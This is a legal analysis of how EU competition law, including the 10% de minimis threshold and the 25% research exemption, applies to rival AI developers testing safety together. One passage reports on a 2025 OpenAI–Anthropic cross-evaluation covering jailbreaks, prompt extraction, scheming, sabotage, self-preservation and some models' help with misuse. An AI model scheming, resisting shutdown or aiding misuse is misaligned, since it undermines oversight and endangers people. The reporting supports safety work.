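# Market-share safe harbours in EU competition law as a model for shared AI safety testing

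## How competition law applies when rival AI developers test for safety together

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree among themselves. It is best known for banning price-fixing cartels, but it covers any cooperation between competitors, including cooperation with a public purpose. In the European Union the main provision is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive and chief competition enforcer, has softened this broad prohibition with safe harbours, which let firms know in advance that an agreement meeting stated conditions will not count as unlawful. Two of these depend on market share. The Commission treats most agreements between competitors as harmless when the parties together hold 10% of the market or less, and it exempts joint research when their combined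 share is no more than 25%.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have begun to test one another's models for dangerous behaviour and to exchange information about threats. It helps to know what Article 101 forbids, and whether legal doubt keeps these companies from cooperating, before asking whether a market-share rule could protect that work.

### What Article 101 prohibits

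Article 101(1) TFEU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, Article 101(2) makes them void, and Article 101(3) exempts those whose benefits meet four conditions. An authority or claimant alleging a breach must establish several things in order.

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements between independent firms, decisions by associations of firms, and "concerted practices". An agreement can be a common understanding reached by email, without a contract. In a concerted practice, rivals knowingly replace the risks of competing with cooperation, without reaching an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a single meeting among mobile operators could be enough, and that courts may presume a company which stays in the market uses what it heard there. A call between two developers' safety teams is therefore enough contact,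 and any dispute would be over what they discussed. Article 101 does not apply to a company that delays a model purely on its own judgement. It also does not apply to dealings between Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, because EU law treats companies in one group as a single firm.

The cooperation must also be capable of affecting trade between member states. An indirect or potential effect is enough. This condition will rarely be in doubt for AI models that customers in all 27 countries reach through the same website or programming interface.

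An agreement can restrict competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The usual examples are price fixing and market sharing, but the treaty's list also includes agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pause agreement, in which developers agree to delay or limit training or release, comes close to that description. Good motives do not help much at this stage. Irish beef processors argued that their arrangement to buy out part of the industry's surplus capacity would rescue a sector in crisis, but the Court of Justice held in 2008 that it was a restriction by object.

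A closer parallel is the Commission's 2021 decision on diesel cars. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met for years to work on systems that clean exhaust gas with a urea solution. The companies had also agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. For this, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' common standard for the filler neck or to their joint work on dosing software.

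Any other agreement is at most a restriction by effect, which is unlawful only if someone shows that it harms competition appreciably. This requires comparing prices, output, quality or innovation under the agreement with what they would have been without it. The word "appreciably" excludes agreements with only minor effects, and the Commission's 2014 De Minimis Notice sets the 10% figure for identifying them. A small market share does not excuse a restriction by object, because the Court of Justice treats such restrictions as appreciable by nature.

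An agreement that fails under paragraph 1 can still survive under Article 101(3), if:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit;
- it does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies have to prove all four conditions. Shared safety testing has a good claim to meet the first, since finding a dangerous flaw before release plainly improves the product. The indispensability condition would do more to determine what the companies may share. Two developers can hardly run a common test without sharing it, but they don't need to tell each other when they plan to launch.

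Until 2004, firms could notify an agreement to the Commission and receive an individual exemption. Now a company's lawyers ordinarily assess the agreement themselves, and the company bears the risk that they are wrong. The Commission can still issue informal guidance letters on novel questions, but these do not bind courts. The end of individual exemptions is why Constantin (2026) wrote, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that Europe has no waiver to grant, though that is a little too stark given the guidance letters.

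### Why it reaches American companies, and what a breach costs

EU competition law applies regardless of where a company is based. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to producers based outside the Community, including American ones, because they had carried out their pricing agreement by selling to European buyers. In *Intel* (2017), it confirmed that EU law also covers conduct abroad that will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the Union. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell in Europe. If they agreed in San Francisco on which models to hold back, EU law would apply because European customers would go without those models too.

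The Commission can fine each firm up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about $35 billion, though actual fines are usually far lower. The offending terms are also void, so a developer could not enforce a partner's promise under them in court. Anyone the agreement harmed can claim full compensation in a national court, where the participants are jointly liable.

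American law is similar. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as automatically illegal ("per se") and judge the rest under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. The similarity matters because almost all the public argument about AI safety cooperation has been about American law.

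### What the developers share

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, lists ways developers could work together on safety. They can pool evaluation infrastructure, either by giving one another access to computing power for safety work or by jointly building models used only to test other models. Smaller developers gain most from this because thorough testing is expensive. Developers can also cross-test, each checking the other's models for failures that the other has come to overlook. They can exchange incident data, which are records of failures, near misses, misuse and attacks, to help one another avoid repeating the same accidents. They can write common standards so that their test results are comparable. Felstead also lists pause agreements, which would take effect when a model crosses a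 safety threshold.

Forms of shared safety testing differ a good deal in what a rival learns. Developers can share a computing cluster without revealing their plans, but an incident report on an unreleased model might reveal that the model exists, what it can do and roughly when it is due. Competition lawyers call this commercially sensitive information, meaning information that lets a firm predict or influence what a rival will do in the market.

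In the best-documented example, from the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results on the same day. According to OpenAI (2025), its staff tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public programming interface. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. Each company switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

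OpenAI's tests covered four areas. In one, testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it; both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They also declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, or covertly working against instructions. Anthropic tested for misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned and o3 the most robust, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making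 drugs.

OpenAI warned against using these results to rank the models. Some of its attack prompts came from people who had developed them against particular OpenAI models and then reused them word for word on Claude, so the tests could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. After running this round without common infrastructure, OpenAI also concluded that more shared test software and standardisation would make the next one easier.

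The exercise seems unlikely to have restricted competition under Article 101. The models were already on sale, the companies published the results instead of sharing them only with each other, and neither promised the other anything about future products. In a later article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggested that the companies may have tested only released models because they feared regulators. This is conjecture, since a developer has ample commercial reason to keep an unreleased model from its closest competitor even without legal concerns.

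Much less is public about the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced what it called a first-of-its-kind information-sharing agreement among its members. The agreement is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how it works. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* credits the Forum with a series of information-sharing efforts, and notes that its members include neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up. The Forum would probably count as an association of undertakings under Article 101, so exchanging information through it would not exempt that exchange from the prohibition. Outsiders cannot tell how the agreement would be judged under EU law, because that would depend on what the members tell one another and how much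 of it concerns future products.

### Does legal doubt keep them from cooperating?

In a submission to an American telecommunications agency (in 2024, according to Felstead), Anthropic asked regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September 2026 in an essay urging the industry to slow down. He wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety.

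A company that asks for a waiver has an interest in saying that one is needed. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (one of the two American antitrust agencies), said that companies seeking regulation and an exemption at the same time were "asking for barriers to entry". He was giving his personal view, which Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is mainly about the slowdown, however, and a developer could want clear rules on testing without wanting a cartel.

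More specific evidence comes from the dispute over adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's outputs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had been doing this to their models on a large scale. No single company sees the whole of such a campaign, so it would help them to compare the accounts, network origins and prompt patterns involved. Yet Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security quotes the testimony as a case study in deterrence.

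Meserole is in a position to know, and his example of a specific conversation that did not take place is better evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty. But the example applies only partly to safety testing. Countering distillation may involve competitors jointly deciding whom to cut off or limiting who gets a new model. A careful lawyer would hesitate over that in any industry, and the companies would be protecting their own commercial lead as well as the public. Running a shared test of whether models help with bioweapons raises no comparable concern. The article also comes from people with a stake in the question, who disclose that they drafted an earlier legislative proposal and advised on the bill now before Congress that would protect such cooperation.

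Competition law could plausibly discourage cooperation on safety testing. Whether an exchange is lawful depends heavily on its facts, legal review takes time, and a busy researcher who expects a long wait may never ask. Employees of leading developers reportedly often say off the record that in-house counsel are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. This deterrent effect should be worse at small companies with few lawyers, although these are also the companies most likely to fit under a 10% threshold. In 2014, the American agencies found that some firms were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had advised against it. A statement that antitrust should be no obstacle did not fully solve the problem, and Congress legislated the following year.

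Legal doubt has not stopped three of the largest AI developers from talking to one another about safety. The cross-test and the Forum's agreement both date from 2025, after the American agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. OpenAI saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), and Lehane pointed to airlines as an industry where rivals have long helped one another on safety. Doubt about the law may still have narrowed what the developers discuss, and projects that lawyers rejected early would leave no public trace.

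Three days later, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, with no leaked documents. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They want triple damages. The complaint is about the pace of development, not testing, and its allegations are unproven. But a general counsel who reads it will notice that the plaintiffs are using a public request for permission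 as evidence against the companies.

Many lawyers think the developers worry too much, at least about testing. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for collective safety work than the talk of waivers suggests. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the American agencies that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition, but also asked for guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts a harder question, about rivals agreeing to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and most still opposed an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law can cope and that guidance would be welcome. Even advocates of reform concede much of this. Felstead allows that most safety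 collaborations might survive scrutiny, and Just Security accepts that the 2015 cybersecurity law may have changed very little about what was allowed, though it made people surer of the limits.

On this evidence, competition law probably does deter rival developers from working together on safety, but it deters some kinds of work more than others. The effect is weakest for tests on released models with published results, which have already happened. It is stronger for work involving unreleased models and joint decisions about customers, and strongest for pause agreements, where the legal risk is serious and not just a result of lawyers' caution.

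There is hardly any direct evidence that Article 101 deters shared safety testing in Europe. Constantin reported in September 2026 that nobody had asked the Commission for clearance, and no developer has publicly named a joint test that it gave up because of EU law. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has since argued that competition in AI itself reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a position that does not suggest eagerness to approve cooperation. The claim that Article 101 deters testing therefore rests on inference from America. That inference is reasonable, since the same legal departments advise on both systems, but European courts, unlike American ones, do not award triple damages.

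## The 10% rule for agreements of minor importance

The Commission has already settled the legal doubt about many agreements between small developers by publishing a market-share threshold that companies can check for themselves. The rule began with a dispute over washing machines.

### The washing-machine case

Josef Erd & Co., a German firm belonging to a Mr Völk, made washing machines and dryers under the brand name Konstant. *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Gand* (Gand, 1969) put its 1963 output at 2,361 machines, about 0.2% of German production. (An advocate general advises the Court of Justice before it decides a case.) In September 1963 the firm made a dealer called Vervaecke its only seller in Belgium and Luxembourg for three years. Belgian sales came to only 200 washing machines in one year, and Erd later sued for the price of 20 machines and the cost of a wasted delivery of 50 more.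 A Munich appeal court was unsure whether the contract was valid and asked the Court of Justice whether the firm's tiny market share made a difference.

The contract gave Vervaecke absolute territorial protection, meaning that nobody else could sell Konstant machines in its area. In *Consten and Grundig* (1966), the European Court of Justice had treated that kind of protection as a restriction by object. In *Völk v Vervaecke* (1969), it held that even such a contract escapes the prohibition if the parties are so weak that the effect on the market is insignificant. The Court still cited *Völk* as settled law on this point in *Case C‑226/11 Expedia Inc. v Autorité de la concurrence and Others* (2012).

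The economic premise is that firms with little market power cannot harm competition much, whatever they agree. Suppose that companies with 9% of a market together cut their sales by a third. Total supply falls by 3%, and rivals can replace it by selling about 3.3% more, so prices hardly move and the companies mostly hurt themselves. If companies with 60% of the market did the same, total supply would fall by 20%. Rivals would have to grow by half to replace it, and prices would rise in the meantime. Market share is only a rough guide to market power, because a small share limits a company's power only if rivals can expand and customers can switch. But a company can usually estimate its market share, whereas market power is hard to measure.

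### The thresholds

The Court put no number on "insignificant", so the Commission set one and later raised it. Its 1997 notice allowed competitors a combined market share of 5%. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission relating to the revision of the 1997 notice* (2001) proposed 10%, and the Commission kept that figure in the De Minimis Notice, which it published in the Official Journal on 30 August 2014. The German text, the European Commission's *Bekanntmachung über Vereinbarungen von geringer Bedeutung* (2014), contains no calculation to justify 10% over 8% or 12%. The figure looks like a judgement about when enforcement is no longer worth the effort.

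For agreements between competitors, the limit is a combined market share of 10%. Companies are competitors if they sell in the same relevant market. A company outside that market counts as a potential competitor if a small but lasting rise in relative prices would probably lead it to invest and enter within a short time. A start-up still training its first model might be a potential competitor of the established developers, but with no sales it would add nothing to the combined share.

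Companies that do not compete may each hold up to 15% of their markets, and the Commission does not add their shares together. A developer with 14% of a market for AI models could therefore hire an outside testing firm that had no more than 15% of its own market. The Commission can set a higher limit here because the two companies have no competition between them to lose. The 10% limit applies where it is hard to tell whether an agreement is between competitors.

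Both limits drop to 5% where many similar supply agreements together close off a market. The textbook example is a beer contract that obliged Mr Delimitis, a publican in Frankfurt, to buy at least 132 hectolitres a year from one brewery. A single contract of this kind shuts out almost nobody. But the German judges who sent his case to the European Court of Justice cited a Commission estimate that some 60% of German outlets had ties to a brewery, which would leave a new brewer few places to sell. The Commission assumes that a supplier with a market share of 5% or less does not usually contribute much to closing off a market, and that such closure is unlikely if the agreements cover less than 30% of the market. Since this rule is about contracts for selling goods and services, a shared test suite would seldom trigger it.

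An agreement keeps its protection if the parties' market shares exceed the relevant limit by no more than two percentage points during two successive calendar years. The 2001 draft had allowed only one point.

Below the limits, the European Commission promises not to open a case, either on a complaint or on its own initiative. If it opens one because the companies underestimated their shares, it will not fine those that can show they calculated them in good faith. The promise also covers concerted practices and decisions by associations, so developers who cooperate through an industry body can rely on it too. It matters most for agreements that no block exemption covers. According to the notice, that means most kinds of agreement between competitors, apart from joint research and agreements to specialise in making different products.

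### Adding up the shares

To calculate its market share, a company first has to define the relevant market by product and geographic area. It then divides the value of its own sales by the value of all sales in that market. If those values aren't available, it can use estimates based on other reliable data, including sales volumes.

The parties must stay under the limit on every market that their agreement affects. Developers with a combined 9% of sales of general chat assistants and 14% of sales of coding tools would therefore not qualify if their agreement affected both markets. Whether an agreement qualifies thus depends on how the market is defined, which is far from clear for AI models.

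A party's market share includes the shares of its whole group. The notice counts any company in which a party can exercise more than half the votes, can appoint more than half the board, or has the right to run the business. It also counts a parent that has one of these powers over the party, and the parent's other subsidiaries. If a developer with 4% belongs to a group that also owns another model company with 3%, the developer's share counts as 7%, even if the other company does not know about the agreement.

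When several companies jointly control another, each takes an equal part of its market share, so a joint venture with a 4% market share adds two percentage points to each of two parents. An investor with 40% of the votes but none of the listed powers adds nothing to a developer's share, even if the developer could not survive without its money. The test is legal control, so influence from lending money or supplying computing power counts only if it brings that control.

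### Three small developers and a test suite

Suppose three independent developers, A, B and C, sell competing AI models and have 3%, 2% and 4% of the only relevant market. They agree to build and maintain a common suite of prompts and scoring programs that tests whether a model will help someone make a weapon. Each developer runs the suite on its own models and decides for itself what to do about the results. They do not discuss prices, customers or launch dates.

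The three are competitors, so the 10% limit applies to their combined share. That share is 9%, so the agreement is within the limit. They then begin to win customers.

| Year | A | B | C | Combined market share | Position under the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 4% | 9% | Within the 10% limit |
| 2 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.5% | Over the limit, within the two-point tolerance |
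| 3 | 4% | 2.5% | 6% | 12.5% | Outside the notice |

In the second year the developers' market share is 11.5%, which is 1.5 points over the 10% threshold, and the tolerance protects them. In the third year it is 12.5%, more than two points over, so the tolerance no longer applies. Had their share stayed at 11.5%, the tolerance would have covered the third year too but, on the ordinary reading of the notice, not the fourth. The test suite has not changed since the first year, and the developers have lost their protection only because their models sold well.

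The developers could have lost the safe harbour sooner. If a larger company that already owned a model business with a 4% share had bought a majority of C in the first year, the combined share would have risen from 9% to 13%. A careful contract would require each developer to tell the others when its ownership changes. To calculate their combined share, the developers could exchange annual revenue figures fairly safely, but a monthly breakdown by customer would give rivals commercially sensitive information and could itself raise competition concerns.

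### What happens above 10%

Losing the safe harbour does not make the test suite unlawful. The Commission states in the notice that agreements above the limits may still have only minor effects on competition, and the European Court of Justice repeated the point in *Expedia*. Anyone challenging the agreement would have to prove that its effects appreciably restrict competition.

An agreement's effect can also be insignificant for reasons other than the parties' size. In *Bagnasco* (1999), the Court found no appreciable restriction in an agreement among members of a banking association that ruled out fixed interest rates for credit on current accounts, because any variation in the rate depended on objective factors such as changes in the money market. The Court did not rely on the banks' market position for this finding. Developers with large market shares could similarly argue that a common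 bioweapons test leaves them as free as before to compete on price, quality and speed.

With a combined share of 12.5%, A, B and C still have a strong case. Their customers can choose from companies with the other 87.5% of the market, and each of the three can still run extra tests or release a model whenever it likes, so it is hard to see what harm an authority would find. But they have lost certainty, because a market-share calculation is no longer enough and they now need a lawyer's opinion. That opinion would not rest on a precise test, since Bergqvist's *When Do Agreements Restrict Competition in EU Competition Law?* counts the point at which an effect becomes appreciable among the questions that EU law has left open.

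If the effect turned out to be appreciable, the developers could still try to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3) or rely on the block exemption for joint research, which has a higher market-share limit of 25%.

### Agreements that no market share protects

The Commission excludes all restrictions by object from the notice, since a small market share does not excuse them. For agreements between competitors, it specifically mentions those that directly or indirectly aim to fix prices, limit production or sales, or divide up markets or customers. It also excludes agreements containing any restriction listed as hardcore in a present or future block exemption, so the list of forbidden clauses can change without an amendment to the notice. The University of Bergen notes that a separate Commission staff paper collects examples of restrictions by object.

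The exclusion follows the *Expedia* judgment. In 2001 the French railway company SNCF wanted to sell more tickets and travel online. It made a series of agreements with Expedia, the American online travel agent, and they set up a joint subsidiary that ran a travel agency on SNCF's booking site. In February 2009 the French competition authority fined both companies for promoting that subsidiary at the expense of other travel agencies. The authority put their market shares above 10%. Expedia argued that the authority had overestimated them, but the Paris appeal court did not rule directly on the figures, because it thought the authority could act even below the threshold. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, asked the Court of Justice whether this was right.

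The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2012 that the French authority was entitled to act as long as the agreement appreciably restricted competition. It also held that restrictions by object are appreciable by nature, whatever their actual effects. Mondaq's *French Supreme Court Confirms the Ability of NCAs to Take Action* reports that the Cour de cassation then confirmed the authority's right to act. Expedia, the French government and the Commission had all questioned whether the partnership was a restriction by object, but the Court of Justice left that question to the French courts.

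This is hard to reconcile with *Völk*, where a restriction escaped the prohibition because the parties were so small, even though the Court had condemned that kind of restriction by object. In its 2001 draft, the European Commission still accepted that hardcore restrictions might escape for that reason, even though they could not benefit from the thresholds. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013), a British research centre, sharply criticised the judgment, calling it unacceptable to find an appreciable effect where the parties have, say, 2% of the market. It also objected that the Court had departed from a long line of cases almost in passing. King (2015) wrote that the ruling had made the relationship between the two ideas uncertain.

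The critics are right on the economics, because if weak firms cannot harm competition, they cannot harm it by fixing prices either. The defence of the rule is practical. Banning price fixing between small firms rarely destroys any benefit, and a flat ban is easier to enforce than one that lets every small cartel dispute how the market is defined.

The Court of Justice somewhat limited the effect of *Expedia* in *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires*, decided on 11 September 2014. It held that restriction by object must be read narrowly, to cover only agreements that are harmful enough in themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Competition Law Compliance* (2014) said that this had "drastically altered the legal landscape". Fewer agreements now fall into the category, but a small market share still does not protect those that do.

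Suppose that in the first year, with a combined market share of 9%, A, B and C agree that none will release a new model for six months after any of them fails the weapons test. The Commission would very probably treat this agreement as a restriction of output by object, and the notice would then not apply, however small their share. If they included the promise in the contract for the test suite, that contract would lose the notice's protection too, because the notice excludes any agreement that contains such a restriction. A promise to test no more thoroughly than the suite requires would also be legally risky, for much the same reason that the carmakers' promises about exhaust cleaning were.

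The developers might answer that a delay after a failed safety test is not harmful by nature. Courts do look at an agreement's content, aims and context, and this argument has had a better chance of succeeding since *Cartes Bancaires*. But the developers could not know in advance whether a court would accept it, so it would not give them a safe harbour. The Commission can also choose which of the agreements excluded from the notice to investigate. It might well ignore three companies with 9% of the market, but they could not rely on that.

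### Who has to follow the notice

*Expedia* also settled how far companies can rely on the 10% threshold. The Commission limited its own discretion by publishing the notice. If it prosecuted an agreement that the notice protects, it would breach the principles of equal treatment, which requires an authority to treat like cases alike, and legitimate expectations, which allows people to rely on an authority's assurances. The notice does not bind national authorities or courts. The European Court of Justice pointed out that the Commission had stated this in the 2001 version and had published it in the "C" series of the Official Journal, which carries information and opinions, instead of the "L" series for binding law. National authorities had not declared that they would abide by it either. They may consider the thresholds as one factor among others.

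Expedia argued that punishing companies below a published threshold was unfair. The Court disagreed because the prohibition comes from the treaty and the notice stated that it did not bind national authorities.

In the first year, the Commission would leave A, B and C's test suite alone, but the German or French authority could still investigate it, and a customer could sue over it in a national court. To succeed, either would have to prove an appreciable effect on competition, which is unlikely at 9%. EU law also stops national authorities from using their own cartel rules to ban an agreement that can affect trade between member states but does not appreciably restrict competition under Article 101. The remaining risk is mostly the cost of responding to an investigation or lawsuit.

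### Agreements too small to affect trade

Another presumption can help very small companies. Article 101 requires an effect on trade between member states, and in its 2004 guidelines the Commission presumes that this effect is not appreciable if the parties have both no more than 5% of any affected market and no more than €40 million in turnover from the products concerned. The 2014 notice confirms that such agreements normally fall outside Article 101 even if their object is to restrict competition. Greenberg Traurig's *The European Commission Updates an Important Safe Harbor* welcomed this clarification, which matched how practitioners had read the rules for some time.

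The turnover limit greatly narrows this presumption. Companies with a combined 5% of a market stay within the €40 million limit only if the whole market is worth €800 million a year or less. A and B, with exactly 5% between them, would qualify in a market of that size but not in one worth €2 billion, where their sales would be €100 million. Including C takes the combined share above 5%, so the presumption would not cover the three companies' agreement to delay releases.

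The notice adds that agreements between small and medium-sized companies do not normally affect trade between member states either. In its 2004 guidelines, the Commission explains that such companies tend to do business locally, but warns that those active across borders may still come under EU law. An AI start-up with customers across Europe fits that assumption poorly. A company that falls outside Article 101 in this way must still comply with national competition law, and most member states have a prohibition modelled on the European one.

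## Pooling evaluation infrastructure under the 25% research exemption

Developers that exceed the 10% limit can use the block exemption for research and development, which covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. Unlike the De Minimis Notice, it applies even to agreements that appreciably restrict competition, because the Commission presumes that the benefits of joint research outweigh the harm when the parties have limited market power.

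### A rule that binds national courts

The Council gave the Commission the power to exempt research agreements as a category in 1971. The current rules are in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066*, which took effect on 1 July 2023 for 12 years. Article 101(1) does not apply to a research agreement that meets the regulation's conditions. The companies must show that their agreement meets them, but they don't have to prove the four conditions of Article 101(3) one by one.

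Unlike the notice, the regulation binds national authorities and courts. If a customer sued over an exempt agreement in a German court, the claim under Article 101 would fail. Germany's competition authority could not ban the agreement under national cartel law either. As under the notice, the developers could work through an industry body.

The Commission expects consumers to gain from joint research through new or improved products, earlier launches or lower prices. Felstead quotes this reasoning when he argues for cooperation between American developers. The reasoning applies reasonably well to shared safety testing, since a model with fewer dangerous faults is an improved product, although good testing will sometimes delay a launch.

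### An evaluation centre as research

Suppose that developers A, B and C, whose combined share of the market for AI models has reached 12.5%, now want to share more than a set of prompts. They set up a jointly owned evaluation centre with a fourth developer, D, whose 10% share brings the combined total to 22.5%. The centre has its own computing cluster, develops test suites and employs a red team, which attacks models to find their faults. All four developers fund the centre and lend it staff.

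The regulation's definition of research and development includes "technical testing of products or processes" and setting up the necessary facilities "up to demonstrator scale". The second phrase is easier to apply to a pilot factory than to a computing cluster. A cluster that the centre uses to develop and try out tests should qualify, but probably not if the members also use it to train their commercial models, because that training is production.

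However, the research must aim at a new product, technology or process, which the regulation calls the contract product or contract technology, so testing alone isn't enough. For the evaluation centre, that product or technology would be its test suites and attack methods. The centre can then use them on the members' models, because the exemption covers joint exploitation of the results, which includes applying a technology developed through the research. But the results must be indispensable to whatever the members jointly exploit, and they must either be protected by intellectual property rights or be secret, useful know-how. Copyright in the test software would satisfy the second requirement even after the centre published the software.

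The research exemption would be less likely to cover a centre that only ran tests written by others, or a general promise to cooperate. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission gives the example of three leading renewable energy companies that sign a memorandum setting out a common research agenda. The memorandum is not a research agreement under the regulation because it contains no specific project. It also does not restrict competition, so the companies do not need an exemption until they agree on specific projects.

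The parties must also do the research jointly, or one must pay another to do it. Companies can work jointly through a common team or organisation, such as the evaluation centre, by hiring a third party together, or by dividing the tasks among themselves. If D had contributed only money, the regulation would treat its part as paid-for research, and the market shares of any other companies D was paying to develop the same tests would also count. A separate contract for those tests with a developer that had 6% of the market would bring the total to 28.5%, above the 25% limit.

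### Which market the testing belongs to

The 25% limit applies only if at least two of the parties are competitors. Under the regulation, an actual competitor already supplies a product, technology or process that the research might improve or replace. A potential competitor would probably make the investment needed to supply one within three years if the agreement did not exist, and a merely theoretical possibility of entry isn't enough.

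How the exemption applies to the evaluation centre depends on whether its research improves tests or models. If the contract product is a test suite, the relevant market is existing evaluation tools and services. A developer that tests only its own models supplies nothing on that market. The members are therefore not competitors for this purpose, and no market-share limit applies, unless at least two of them sell evaluation tools or would probably start doing so within three years. If the centre also developed an automated attacker to replace human red teams, the members would have to check whether any two of them sold red-team services. A replacement counts even when it belongs to a different market from the product it replaces, as compact discs did when they replaced vinyl records.

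An authority could answer that developers look for faults in order to fix them, and that the research therefore improves the models. The relevant market would then be the one for AI models, where all four members compete, and the 25% limit would apply. This argument is stronger if the centre develops safety training that members build into their products than if it only reports faults and leaves each member to decide what to do about them.

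The guidelines' approach to component research offers a partial analogy for safety testing. For agreements outside the block exemption, when companies do research on a component, the Commission considers the market for the final product only if the component is key to that product and at least one party has market power over the product. A safety test is not a component in the ordinary sense, but a developer that will not release a model without the test may struggle to argue that it is unimportant to the model.

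If the four members together held 22.5% of the model market, they would be within the 25% limit and could rely on the exemption without settling the question, as long as no more than one of them was in the evaluation business. If they held 40%, the project's legal status would depend on the answer, and no court or authority has yet ruled on a case like this.

Some safety research may face no market-share threshold, however the market is defined. The threshold does not apply when only one party is an actual or potential competitor, as when a single developer works with universities. It also does not apply when the research would create an entirely new demand, or when it is at an early stage and has no close link to a specific product. Basic research on why models deceive their testers could fall into this last group, even if every frontier developer took part.

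### What happens as the members grow

Members add up their shares on the date they enter into the agreement, much as they do under the notice. They normally use figures for the preceding calendar year, or the average of the previous three years if that year is unrepresentative. If they lack sales figures, they may use other reliable information, including research spending.

Under the regulation, unlike the notice, developers keep the exemption for as long as the research lasts, even if their combined share rises above 25%. If A, B, C and D signed in 2027 with a combined share of 22.5% and had 35% by the end of 2029, the exemption would still cover their research. If they then began selling access to the test suites on 1 January 2030, it would cover joint exploitation for seven years from that date. The Commission allows this period so that market shares can settle and the companies can earn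 a return on their investment. It is less clear when the seven years begin for a test that only the members use, because the period starts when the product or technology first goes on the EU market.

After the seven years, the members must check their combined share again on the market to which the contract product belongs. That may be the market for evaluation tools, even if the first calculation used the market for AI models. Members whose test suite had become the industry standard could therefore exceed 25%, however few models they sold. If their combined share is at or below 25% at that point but later rises above it, the exemption continues for two calendar years after the year in which they first exceed the limit.

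The regulation expires on 30 June 2035. A seven-year period starting in January 2030 would run until the end of 2036, so its last 18 months would depend on whatever replaces the regulation. When the previous regulation expired in 2023, the European Commission gave existing agreements two years to adapt. That transitional period ended on 30 June 2025, according to the Commission's *Block Exemptions* page.

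### Who may use the results

The agreement must give all members full access to the final results as soon as they are available, both for further research and for exploitation. Paying for most of the computing would not entitle D to keep the best attack methods for itself. D could charge the others for access, but not so much that it effectively denied them access. When members divide up the work of exploiting the results, they may agree to limit one another's commercial use, but each must remain free to use the results for further research. A university, or a firm that does research for hire, can agree to use the results only for research.

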